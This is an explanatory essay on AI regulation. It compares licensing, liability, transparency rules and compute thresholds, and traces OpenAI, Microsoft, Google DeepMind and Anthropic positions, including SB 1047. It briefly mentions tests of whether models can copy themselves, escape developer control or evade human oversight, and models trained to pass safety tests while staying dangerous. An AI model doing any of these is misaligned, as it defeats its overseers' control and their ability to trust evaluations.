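# How AI companies that accept catastrophic risk disagree over the way to regulate it

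## The main regulatory instruments and the companies that dispute them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed, and sometimes passed, rules meant to keep these models from causing a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting destructively without being told to. Several developers accept that the danger is real and that some regulation is necessary, but they have opposed particular rules, including licences before release, liability for what users do with a model, and official lists of required tests.

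In July 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote to a California Assembly committee about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt a plan against catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic wrote that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage the risk. The bill was meant to supply those incentives, but Anthropic declined to support it unless the legislature removed most of the penalties a company could face before any harm occurred. A company can consistently ask for regulation and reject a particular bill if it objects to how the bill works and would accept an alternative. To judge whether a company meets that condition, readers need to know what rules are available and how they differ.

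### What the companies say about the risk

Anthropic's two main American competitors have made similar statements more recently. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He asked governments to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) stated as company policy that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules.

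The fullest recent statement of catastrophic risk from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a personal essay by its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). Hassabis wrote that frontier models already threaten cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow, and that a commercial and geopolitical race is advancing the technology faster than anyone's understanding of it. In October, he told a summit in Dublin that larger incidents than that year's AI hacking cases could arrive within a year or two if security does not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The laboratory's official documents also accept that AI poses catastrophic risk. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version of its safety framework, its written plan for assessing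 and limiting such risk, as a way to identify and mitigate "severe risks from advanced AI models".

### Five instruments

*Pre-approval licensing* forbids a company to train or release a model until a public authority has approved it. Medicines are regulated in a similar way. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), points out that a drug company must prove a medicine is sufficiently safe before selling it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models.

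*Liability* makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for any harm it caused, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take *reasonable care*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule; the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. With AI, the person who does the damage will often be a user rather than the developer, which is known as *downstream misuse*, so a liability law must also settle when a developer is liable for what someone else did with its model.

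*Prescriptive rules* specify which tests a company must run or which safeguards it must use. *Process rules* require a company to have a safety process and follow it, but let the company choose the content. Ritchie and colleagues prefer something close to process rules, in which the law sets a principle, such as that a company must not impose intolerable risks on society, and the company works out how to meet it. A regulator can back either kind of rule with *pre-harm enforcement*, which means fines or orders against a company whose safety measures are inadequate even if nobody has been harmed yet. Some developers who accept the duty to have a safety plan still object to such enforcement.

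*Transparency rules* require a company to publish its safety practices and test results and to report incidents. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

A *compute threshold* is the number of training operations above which a rule covers a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The version of SB 1047 that Anthropic criticised set the threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million. Ritchie and colleagues divide a regulatory regime into its scope, its requirements and the institution that runs it. A threshold supplies only the scope, so a law must combine it with another instrument to impose any duty. A company can therefore accept a duty but dispute the threshold, or the reverse. Hassabis, for example, would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as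 frontier models, and would eventually require those models to pass an assessment before release in the United States.

### One case under each instrument

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It tests the model for dangerous abilities, finds some, adds safeguards and releases it. Nine months later, a user bypasses the safeguards and has the model break into a hospital group's computers, causing $1 billion in damage.

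| Instrument | When it acts | Who decides | What the decision-maker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training | A legislature, or an agency with power to change the number | How closely training operations track danger |
| Pre-approval licensing | Before training or before release | A public authority | Whether this model will be safe enough in the hands of its future users |
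| Prescriptive testing rule | Before release | The agency that writes the list of tests | Which tests reveal dangerous abilities, including in models that do not exist yet |
| Transparency rule | When the company publishes, and again after the attack | The company chooses its practices; an authority checks its disclosures | What the company actually did, and whether that matches what it published |
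| Liability for lack of reasonable care | After the attack | A court | What the company did, what a careful company would have done, and whether the difference contributed to the attack |
| Strict liability | After the attack | A court | How large the damage was, and whether the model caused it |

If the threshold is 10^26 training operations, the company is subject to whatever duties the law attaches to reaching it. Had the company achieved the same abilities with 9 × 10^25 operations, those duties would not have applied, but the hospitals would have suffered the same damage. Ritchie and colleagues expect such thresholds to need adjustment for this sort of reason, since newer reasoning models also gain ability from computation during use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

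A licensing authority has to predict, from test results and a safety plan, whether the safeguards will hold against people who will have months to try to defeat them. It also needs enough staff to do this for every release. Commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a testing requirement binds companies only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, allows.

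Whoever writes a prescriptive rule need not judge this particular model, but must know the field well enough to choose the right tests in advance. If the rule includes no test for the kind of break-in the user carried out, the company can comply in full and the attack can still happen. A process rule leaves the choice of tests to the company, which knows its model better but also has a reason to choose tests the model will pass.

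Under a transparency rule, the authority can act before the attack if the company promised a test and then skipped it. If the company published a weak plan and followed it, the authority has no grounds to intervene, although customers can switch to another company and a court may later treat the plan as evidence. After the attack, the company must report it.

Under liability, no public body steps in until harm has occurred, but the company may change its conduct much earlier because it expects to pay. Shavell's analysis shows how this works and where it fails. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the total *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. In the hospital case, *h* is $1 billion. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2 per cent without extra safeguards, 0.5 per cent with safeguards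 that cost $5 million, and 0.4 per cent with safeguards that cost $20 million. The totals are then $20 million, $10 million and $24 million, so spending $5 million is best.

Under strict liability the company bears the full total, so it chooses by itself to spend $5 million, and the court does not need to know the probabilities. Under a reasonable-care standard the company also spends $5 million if the court sets the standard there, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. But the court must then work out the right level of care, which experts disagree about. Shavell notes that errors at this step can lead companies to take too much care. A company that meets the standard also does not pay for the accidents that remain (an expected $5 million in this example), so it has reason to carry on more of the risky activity than is good for society.

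Both versions assume that the company can pay. If it has only $200 million, skipping safeguards exposes it to an expected payment of 2 per cent of that, or $4 million. This is less than the safeguards cost, so the company does better to skip them under either rule. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. The company also does better to skip them if victims have only a one-in-five chance of tracing the attack to the model and winning in court, unless the court multiplies the damages by five to make up for the cases in which victims recover nothing. A large developer could probably pay for the harm to the hospitals, but could hardly pay for a pandemic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes to close part of this gap by combining liability without fault with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary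 policies exclude.

### Three positions that can sound alike

A common objection to rules that apply before harm occurs is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models reliably. This objection can lead to three quite different conclusions.

One conclusion is that *this rule is badly designed*. This objection is a design critique if the speaker would accept another binding rule with the same aim. In the hospital case, the speaker might oppose a government list of tests but agree that the company should pay if its carelessness contributed to the attack. Anthropic made this kind of critique in its letter when it asked California to rely on liability instead of most pre-harm enforcement.

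Another is that *this rule is right but should come later*. Hassabis proposes that developers first submit their models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that a pass become compulsory once the assessment has proved "effective and robust". He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that the new body should ideally be at work before the end of the year, but that date is for the voluntary stage. In his essay, he gives no date for the compulsory stage and no measure of success, and he doesn't say who would declare the condition met, so the compulsory stage could be delayed indefinitely even if he sincerely intends it.

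Such a position can also change. Lehane announced that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before, citing the recent jump in capabilities. He did not explain the earlier reluctance, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had objected to the bills' timing or their content. A company may also object to both timing and design. Anthropic conceded in its letter that pre-harm enforcement might make sense in a more mature industry, which is an argument about timing, but the rest of the letter criticizes design.

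The last conclusion is that there should be *no binding rule* on developers, now or later. People who hold this view may still favour voluntary commitments, or laws against harmful uses. Ritchie and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's argument that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. The state would then prosecute the hospitals' attacker but place no obligations on the developer. Ritchie and colleagues reply that regulation in other industries covers several stages at once. Aircraft manufacturers must meet safety standards, for example, but airlines must also maintain the aircraft and pilots must fly them competently. At the Dublin summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that some companies in the industry have an allergy to regulation that they need to get over, The News International reported.

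A general call for sensible regulation is consistent with all three positions. Readers can tell them apart only when a speaker names the binding rule that should replace the rejected one, or the event that should bring a postponed rule into force. Even then, a company's conduct is better evidence of its intentions than what it says.

### Why agreement about the risk does not settle the choice

Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still favour different instruments, because the choice depends on other facts. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

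For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers generally know more about their models than officials do, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers. Liability is also cheaper to administer when accidents are rare, because its costs arise only after harm. But the largest harms would exceed any company's assets, victims may struggle to show which model an attacker used, and no payment can restore lost lives. Shavell concluded in 1983 that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints in important respects. If the companies describe the danger correctly, frontier AI looks more like those activities than like the ones that cause ordinary accidents.

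Someone who fears AI-assisted attacks could consistently argue against mandatory rules on the grounds that they might delay defences. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, though he does not use this as an argument against mandatory rules. A licence that held back a dangerous model for three months might hold back a useful defensive tool for just as long.

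If Anthropic is right that private incentives are inadequate and existing law does not correct them, it is hard to defend having no binding rule, unless one believes that any rule would make matters worse, for instance by driving development to countries with weaker safeguards. But this premise does not show that liability should replace rules that apply before harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better for society, because regulators lack knowledge and liability loses force when companies avoid being sued or cannot pay damages. A developer that accepts liability but rejects pre-harm enforcement must therefore also show that officials would choose the wrong precautions often enough to outweigh the harm that enforcement prevents.

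## Pre-approval licensing, 2023 to 2025: company support and later opposition

Pre-approval licensing gives officials more say over a company's precautions than any other regulatory tool, because the company cannot go ahead until they approve. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it in May 2023. Two years later in the Senate, OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft's president spoke against prior approval.

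### The requests of May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold, according to a rush transcript published the same day (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

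Altman became more definite under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether companies should need a licence for such tools. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, and he agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

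He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to draw the line, but that he would prefer a list of abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a different, lighter framework for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects with less capable models.

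Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to eventually need an international authority for the most capable systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting such measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. They did not list licensing among the authority's powers, but they evidently had it in mind, since they wanted less capable projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

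Microsoft published its own plan that same month. Its president, Brad Smith, presented five points in Washington, including new regulations and licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* Microsoft's paper *Governing AI* also proposed a separate licence for data centres that run AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids. To obtain it, an operator would have to build in a second way for people to regain control if the application's safeguards failed. An operator could hold this licence even if no official had approved the model itself.

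Later in 2023, Microsoft made a similar proposal to India. According to The Northlines, the company advocated licences that depended on security protections and compliance with export controls. It also offered to help the government define the threshold and requirements for a licence.

### Who disagreed at the time

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified at the same hearing as Altman. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Hendrix records that she did not think the country needed a new agency, but when Graham asked about licences she answered "some of them potentially, yes". Montgomery argued that existing agencies already had authority in their own fields and that the country should not delay regulating present risks. Google also preferred to rely on existing agencies.

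Senator Christopher Coons answered her that the existing agencies lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need. Senator Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so lawmakers cannot easily sort general-purpose models by use. Sorting by use is even harder for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not tell a regulator.

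Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, also objected. A company that runs its models on its own computers, such as OpenAI, can change or withdraw them after release, so a regulator could approve them provisionally and monitor the results. Downloaded copies of an open model cannot be recalled, so the regulator would have to decide once, accounting for everything others might later do to the model, and would have good reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Licensing is therefore a greater threat to open developers, but the public also benefits more from a check before release when a model is open.

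Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, wanted a stricter review than IBM did. He proposed that developers make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and that qualified outside scientists judge it before wide deployment. He also wanted a monitoring agency with the power to recall products.

### The Senate testimony of May 2025

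Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. According to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), committee chairman Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to America's chances in the AI race to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Smith agreed and warned that preapproval requirements, including those of individual states, "would really slow innovation".

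Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. This summary is broader than Cruz's question, which was about government approval. In written answers to the committee, OpenAI defended its own testing before release.

Altman's explanation had little to do with tests for catastrophic risk. He said that AI development depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that American influence depends on making the products people most want to use. His examples of potentially damaging rules were uncompetitive limits on training data, obstacles to building infrastructure, and restrictions that stop companies from making the best products. Only the last is relevant to a safety licence. He also said he was nervous about standards "being set too early", but he did not object to a government body adopting them once the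 industry had worked out what they should be.

The two testimonies do not strictly contradict each other. In 2023 Altman asked for licences above a high threshold, and in 2025 he rejected a process that Cruz had described as heavy-handed and had not confined to the most capable models. But Altman did not draw that distinction in his answer or say that he still favoured a narrower licence. His 2023 reasoning would also favour licensing in 2025, because it tied the need for licences to growing capability, and models had become more capable. Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, observed that the hearings had shifted from how to rein AI in to how to build it out.

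When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient, he said no, adding that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers want to trust an aircraft without testing it themselves. The comparison is in tension with his answer to Cruz, since passengers can trust aircraft partly because a public authority has approved the design. He named no binding rule to replace approval in either answer. In its written answers, OpenAI praised its voluntary partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Government review was still voluntary in September 2026, when Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model.

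### The arguments against approval

Altman's worry about early standards matters because officials need a pass mark to decide whether to grant a licence. For a new heart drug, they can check whether fewer patients died in a trial. But nobody can yet say which test results would show that a model adds acceptably little to the risk of a pandemic. Without a pass mark, officials may approve everything or refuse licences arbitrarily.

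An incomplete standard may still be useful. Altman suggested tests for particular abilities in 2023. Microsoft reported that year that outside testers at the Alignment Research Center had examined whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade human oversight, and had found them not capable enough to do so. A licensing law could start with a short list of such abilities and hold back only the models that have them and lack adequate safeguards. It would miss dangers that are not on the list, but those would also go unchecked without a licensing law. Altman's alternative is for the industry to settle the standards before the government adopts them. A weakness of both this and Hassabis's timetable is that the companies the rule would bind can decide when it is ready.

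A regulator also knows less about a model than the company that built it. Drug regulators handle the same problem by making the applicant produce the evidence, and Marcus's safety case would do this for AI. The company would still choose what to show, so the regulator would need direct access to the model and perhaps to information about its training. Hendrix records that Marcus told the 2023 hearing that the more closely a model's training data resembles a test, the less the test reveals about how the model handles anything new. A reviewer who does not know what the company trained the model on therefore cannot judge whether a good score would carry over to new problems.

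In 2025, senators and executives objected to licensing most strongly because of the delay it could cause. When a senator asked Smith about electricity, he said Microsoft usually obtained its state and local permits for data centres in six to nine months, but the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. A wait that long for a model licence could outlast the model's commercial life. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", so even a shorter wait might matter.

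Yet OpenAI had already held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training to test it, as Altman told the Senate in 2023. A review that ran alongside the company's own tests would delay release only if it took longer than they did. Officials could also be allowed to block particular models, as Anthropic proposed in 2026, rather than required to approve every one, so that an overloaded agency would not hold up all releases. Speed is also only part of the competition with China as Smith described it. He expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely, and he wrote that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it. A credible approval might help build that trust.

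Licences can also protect established companies from new competitors. A $10 million review, for example, would equal 1 per cent of the budget for a $1 billion model but 20 per cent for a $50 million one. Altman's capability threshold would exempt the smaller company as long as its model stayed well behind the leaders. If it caught up, it would have to wait for approval while its rivals sold models that were already approved. Microsoft's offer to help India write the licence requirements raises another concern, because a company that helps write them can favour precautions it already takes. Regulators would struggle to write technical standards without consulting the few companies that understand the technology, but they can reduce the advantage to those companies by also consulting independent scientists and small developers, publishing the drafts and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

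Officials might also misuse the power to withhold a licence. An agency could make approval depend on how a model answers political questions. OpenAI recognised part of this problem in 2023, when its founders wrote that the international authority should let countries define what an AI may say. But that would not restrain a country's own licensing agency. A law could restrain it by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons within a deadline and allowing an appeal to a court. The danger also exists without a licensing law. In 2026 the US government was reviewing models under a framework that, Axios reported, the White House did not plan to publish.

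In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government act that stops speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether a licence for AI models would be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher regard pre-approval as sound policy. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

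The closest case Mark and Scher discuss is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, which concerned an encryption program. The program's author argued that he could not teach or publish the method without an arms-export licence, and a district court agreed that the software was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal decision as excluding object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine and that people do not ordinarily read. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, resemble object code in this respect. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights.

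Even if courts extended protection to models, Mark and Scher think a licence would probably survive as an "administrative prior restraint", provided developers had procedural safeguards. They contrast this with a law that classified AI research as secret, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their forecast is plausible but uncertain, since *Bernstein* does not bind other courts and the status of software remains unsettled.

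They see administrative law as a larger obstacle to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so a president could not create a licensing system alone. Even after Congress acted, the agency would have to write detailed rules through procedures that may take longer than a generation of models lasts. Congress could allow faster procedures, but the safeguards that make a licence easier to defend in court take time.

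### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Approval systems often follow a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that acting after a disaster may be too late with AI, and they use three existing regulators as models. Each solves a different problem, and none fits AI entirely.

Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process, a company tests a drug in the laboratory and then in patients, the agency reviews the results, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. An AI regulator could widen access to a model in similar stages, letting a developer offer it to a few hundred vetted users, examining what they found, and then permitting general release. OpenAI's own practice is somewhat similar. In 2023 Altman defended releasing imperfect models, arguing that developers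 learn how to make AI safe through its contact with the world.

But unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with stated uses, a model has countless uses and gains abilities when others connect it to new tools. Some people will also work hard to defeat its safeguards, whereas patients do not try to make a drug more harmful. Marcus gave the example of AutoGPT, which outsiders built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT, and which gave the model access to the internet and to source code. A regulator that had approved ChatGPT a month earlier would have examined a system with fewer abilities.

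The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for manufacturing it. A production certificate would have little purpose for AI, because every copy of a model's weights is identical. Modification is a greater concern, because if a developer trains an approved model further on chemistry, the earlier test results may no longer hold. A law would therefore have to say which changes require a new approval. FAA engineers can also calculate how a wing will behave under a given load, but Marcus told the Senate that even the makers of AI systems did not entirely understand how their systems work, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on testing.

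The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Two-stage approval suits dangers that arise before the public can use a product. Thieves could steal an AI model's weights as soon as training ends, and the model could cause harm while only the company's staff were using it. For this reason, some critics were arguing by 2026 that release is the wrong stage at which to check a model. Mark and Scher would have the government control training as well as release. They compare a reactor's safety features to measures that isolate a model from outside networks and prevent anyone from copying out its weights. But officials would have to grant a training licence before there was a model to test, so they could judge only the developer's plans and security.

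### What an imperfect test achieves

All three regulators can approve something dangerous or hold back something safe, and so could an AI regulator. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 100 new models are dangerous. A test detects 60 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator holds back every model that the test flags and approves the rest.

On average, the regulator holds back 3 of the 5 dangerous models and approves the other 2. It also holds back 9.5 of the 95 safe models. Only about a quarter of the models it holds back are dangerous, so most developers who complain of an unjustified delay will be right. Approval is still somewhat informative, since 2.3 per cent of approved models are dangerous, compared with 5 per cent of all applicants.

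If *H* is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* is the loss from delaying a safe one, the licence prevents 3*H* of harm and causes 9.5*D* of loss, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 3.2 times *D*. This assumes that the developer makes a dangerous model safe while the regulator holds it back, and it leaves out the cost of the review itself. The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the test is.

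| Test | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held up | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 × *D* |
| Detects 60%, wrongly flags 10% | 3 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.2 × *D* |
| Detects 20%, wrongly flags 30% | 1 | 4 | 28.5 | 28.5 × *D* |

The hospital attack in the previous section caused $1 billion in damage. If each dangerous model has a 40 per cent chance of leading to such an attack, *H* is $400 million, and the licence prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm. If holding up a safe model costs $50 million, the delays cost $475 million in total and the licence is worthwhile. At $150 million per safe model, the delays cost more than $1.4 billion, which exceeds the expected harm prevented. Two people who agree about the danger and the accuracy of the test can therefore disagree about the licence because one expects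 short delays and the other expects delays like those for a wetlands permit.

This licence is too permissive if *H* is more than about 43 times *D*, because the expected harm from the 2 dangerous models that pass is then greater than the loss from also holding back every model that the test clears. Someone who believes that a single release could start a pandemic should want a better test, or release in stages, before any approval, since this test misses two dangerous models in five. A second test of the same quality would help only if it found what the first had missed, so it would add no protection against a model that can hide an ability from both.

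The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how well a licence works. Developers who expect a test may fix a dangerous model before they apply, in which case the licence would prevent harm without any refusals. Or they may train the model to pass the test without removing the danger, which would also reduce refusals.

Approval can make the remaining dangerous models more harmful if developers and customers take it as proof of safety and relax their own precautions. Suppose this raises the chance of an attack from each of the 2 approved dangerous models from 40 to 70 per cent. Expected harm then rises by $600 million, which cancels most of the licence's net benefit even when delays cost only $50 million each. Lawmakers can counter this by keeping developers liable after approval for harm caused by their carelessness, so that companies still have a reason to look for dangers the regulator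 missed.

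## California's SB 1047, 2024: penalties before any harm occurs

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, a developer could train and release a model without permission but had to adopt a written plan against catastrophic risk. California could sue over a poor plan before the model had harmed anyone. Anthropic objected mainly to that power, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the whole bill.

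The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured legislators in June that the bill would not create a licensing regime, but the amendments it proposed at the same time came close to creating one. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. By 3 July the legislature had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which would not delay a release.

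### What the bill required in July 2024

Anthropic was responding to the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

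The bill's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered equally severe damage from a model acting with little human oversight, and other comparably grave harms.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to identify tests and results that would provide this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to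 repeat the tests.

After training, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that developers had to "consider". It would also advise the attorney general on violations and draft model jury instructions. The attorney general could sue over any breach. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat, but this condition did not apply to fines. A company that had spent $120 million on computing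 power for training could face a $12 million fine for an inadequate protocol before any accident.

### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic based its objection partly on its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety framework, the first in the industry, yet staff still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic concluded that officials who had never built frontier models could easily be wrong about which precautions work. Companies would then spend money on useless measures, and the state might end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices. Anthropic also said there was reasonable concern that the new office could use its vague mandate to pursue a political agenda or harm start-ups.

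Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence, under which companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state would make sure that they published it and told the truth about following it. If a catastrophe occurred and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist, while a laptop maker cannot realistically stop one from using its product.

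Under the proposal, California could still have acted before any harm occurred against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. But the state could no longer have argued in court, before any harm, that a protocol was too weak. Some critics overstated this change by claiming that it would postpone all enforcement until after a disaster.

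Anthropic also made several smaller, practical requests. It wanted 15 days to report incidents, because a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with them. It thought developers could not specify every test before a training run that might last months. If a court ordered a company to delete a model, Anthropic wanted the company to be allowed to keep a few highly secured copies.

Anthropic's request on whistleblowers was more consequential. The July bill protected employees who told the attorney general about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted it to protect only reports of false statements or breaches of the company's own protocol, since broader protection might encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. But under a weak protocol, an employee could see a serious danger and have no breach to report. *Re: Anthropic's suggested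 SB-1047 amendments*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the attorney general ought to hear about such dangers and suggested limiting the damage from mistaken disclosures instead.

### Whether deterrence would act too late

The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Anthropic meant the prospect of paying damages to deter developers before any harm occurred, but that prospect deters less when the damages would exceed what a developer could pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. A commenter on the LessWrong critique noted that a developer worth $5 billion could pay for a $1 billion disaster but not for a $400 billion one. Smaller disasters might teach developers to be careful, but only if they came before an enormous one.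 The commenter added that nuclear plants pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows.

In the hospital example from the first section, a company with only $200 million saves $2 million by skipping its safeguards, because they cost $5 million and reduce the damages it expects to pay by only $3 million. If the company could also be fined $12 million for skipping them, even before any harm occurred, the safeguards would be the cheaper choice once the chance of that fine exceeded one in six.

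This assumes that officials demand the right safeguards, which in the example cut the total cost to society from $20 million to $10 million. If officials instead demand a $20 million measure that does nothing, the total rises to $40 million. Enforcement therefore saves society $10 million when officials are right and costs it $20 million when they are wrong. Officials must be right more than two-thirds of the time for enforcement to lower costs on average, which supports Anthropic's objection.

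For a $400 billion catastrophe with the same probabilities, the right safeguards would prevent about $6 billion in expected harm, while a useless measure would still waste only $20 million. Officials would need to be right only about once in 300 cases for the rules to break even. Anthropic's argument that officials would often be mistaken is therefore weakest for the catastrophes it fears most, unless a mistaken rule also keeps companies from taking better precautions.

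Anthropic's warning about lock-in would supply that missing step, but lock-in was less likely under the July bill than under a mandatory list of tests. The bill let developers choose their own tests and required them to consider the official guidance, but not to follow it. The LessWrong critique noted that the bill did not prescribe in detail how companies should evaluate their models. Companies might still have felt pressure to follow the guidance, because the office that wrote it would also advise the attorney general. Their safety staff might then have spent their time on whatever officials recommended.

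Critics also asked who would judge a protocol under Anthropic's plan. The LessWrong critique expected courts to do this. It thought they were less open to capture by industry than an agency but almost certain to lack technical experts. Courts have an advantage over an agency because they can see which safeguard failed after a catastrophe. But Anthropic wanted courts to compare the protocol with best practices, and the letter's main argument was that best practices did not yet exist. If a court could only compare a company with its competitors, companies with equally weak protocols could all appear careful.

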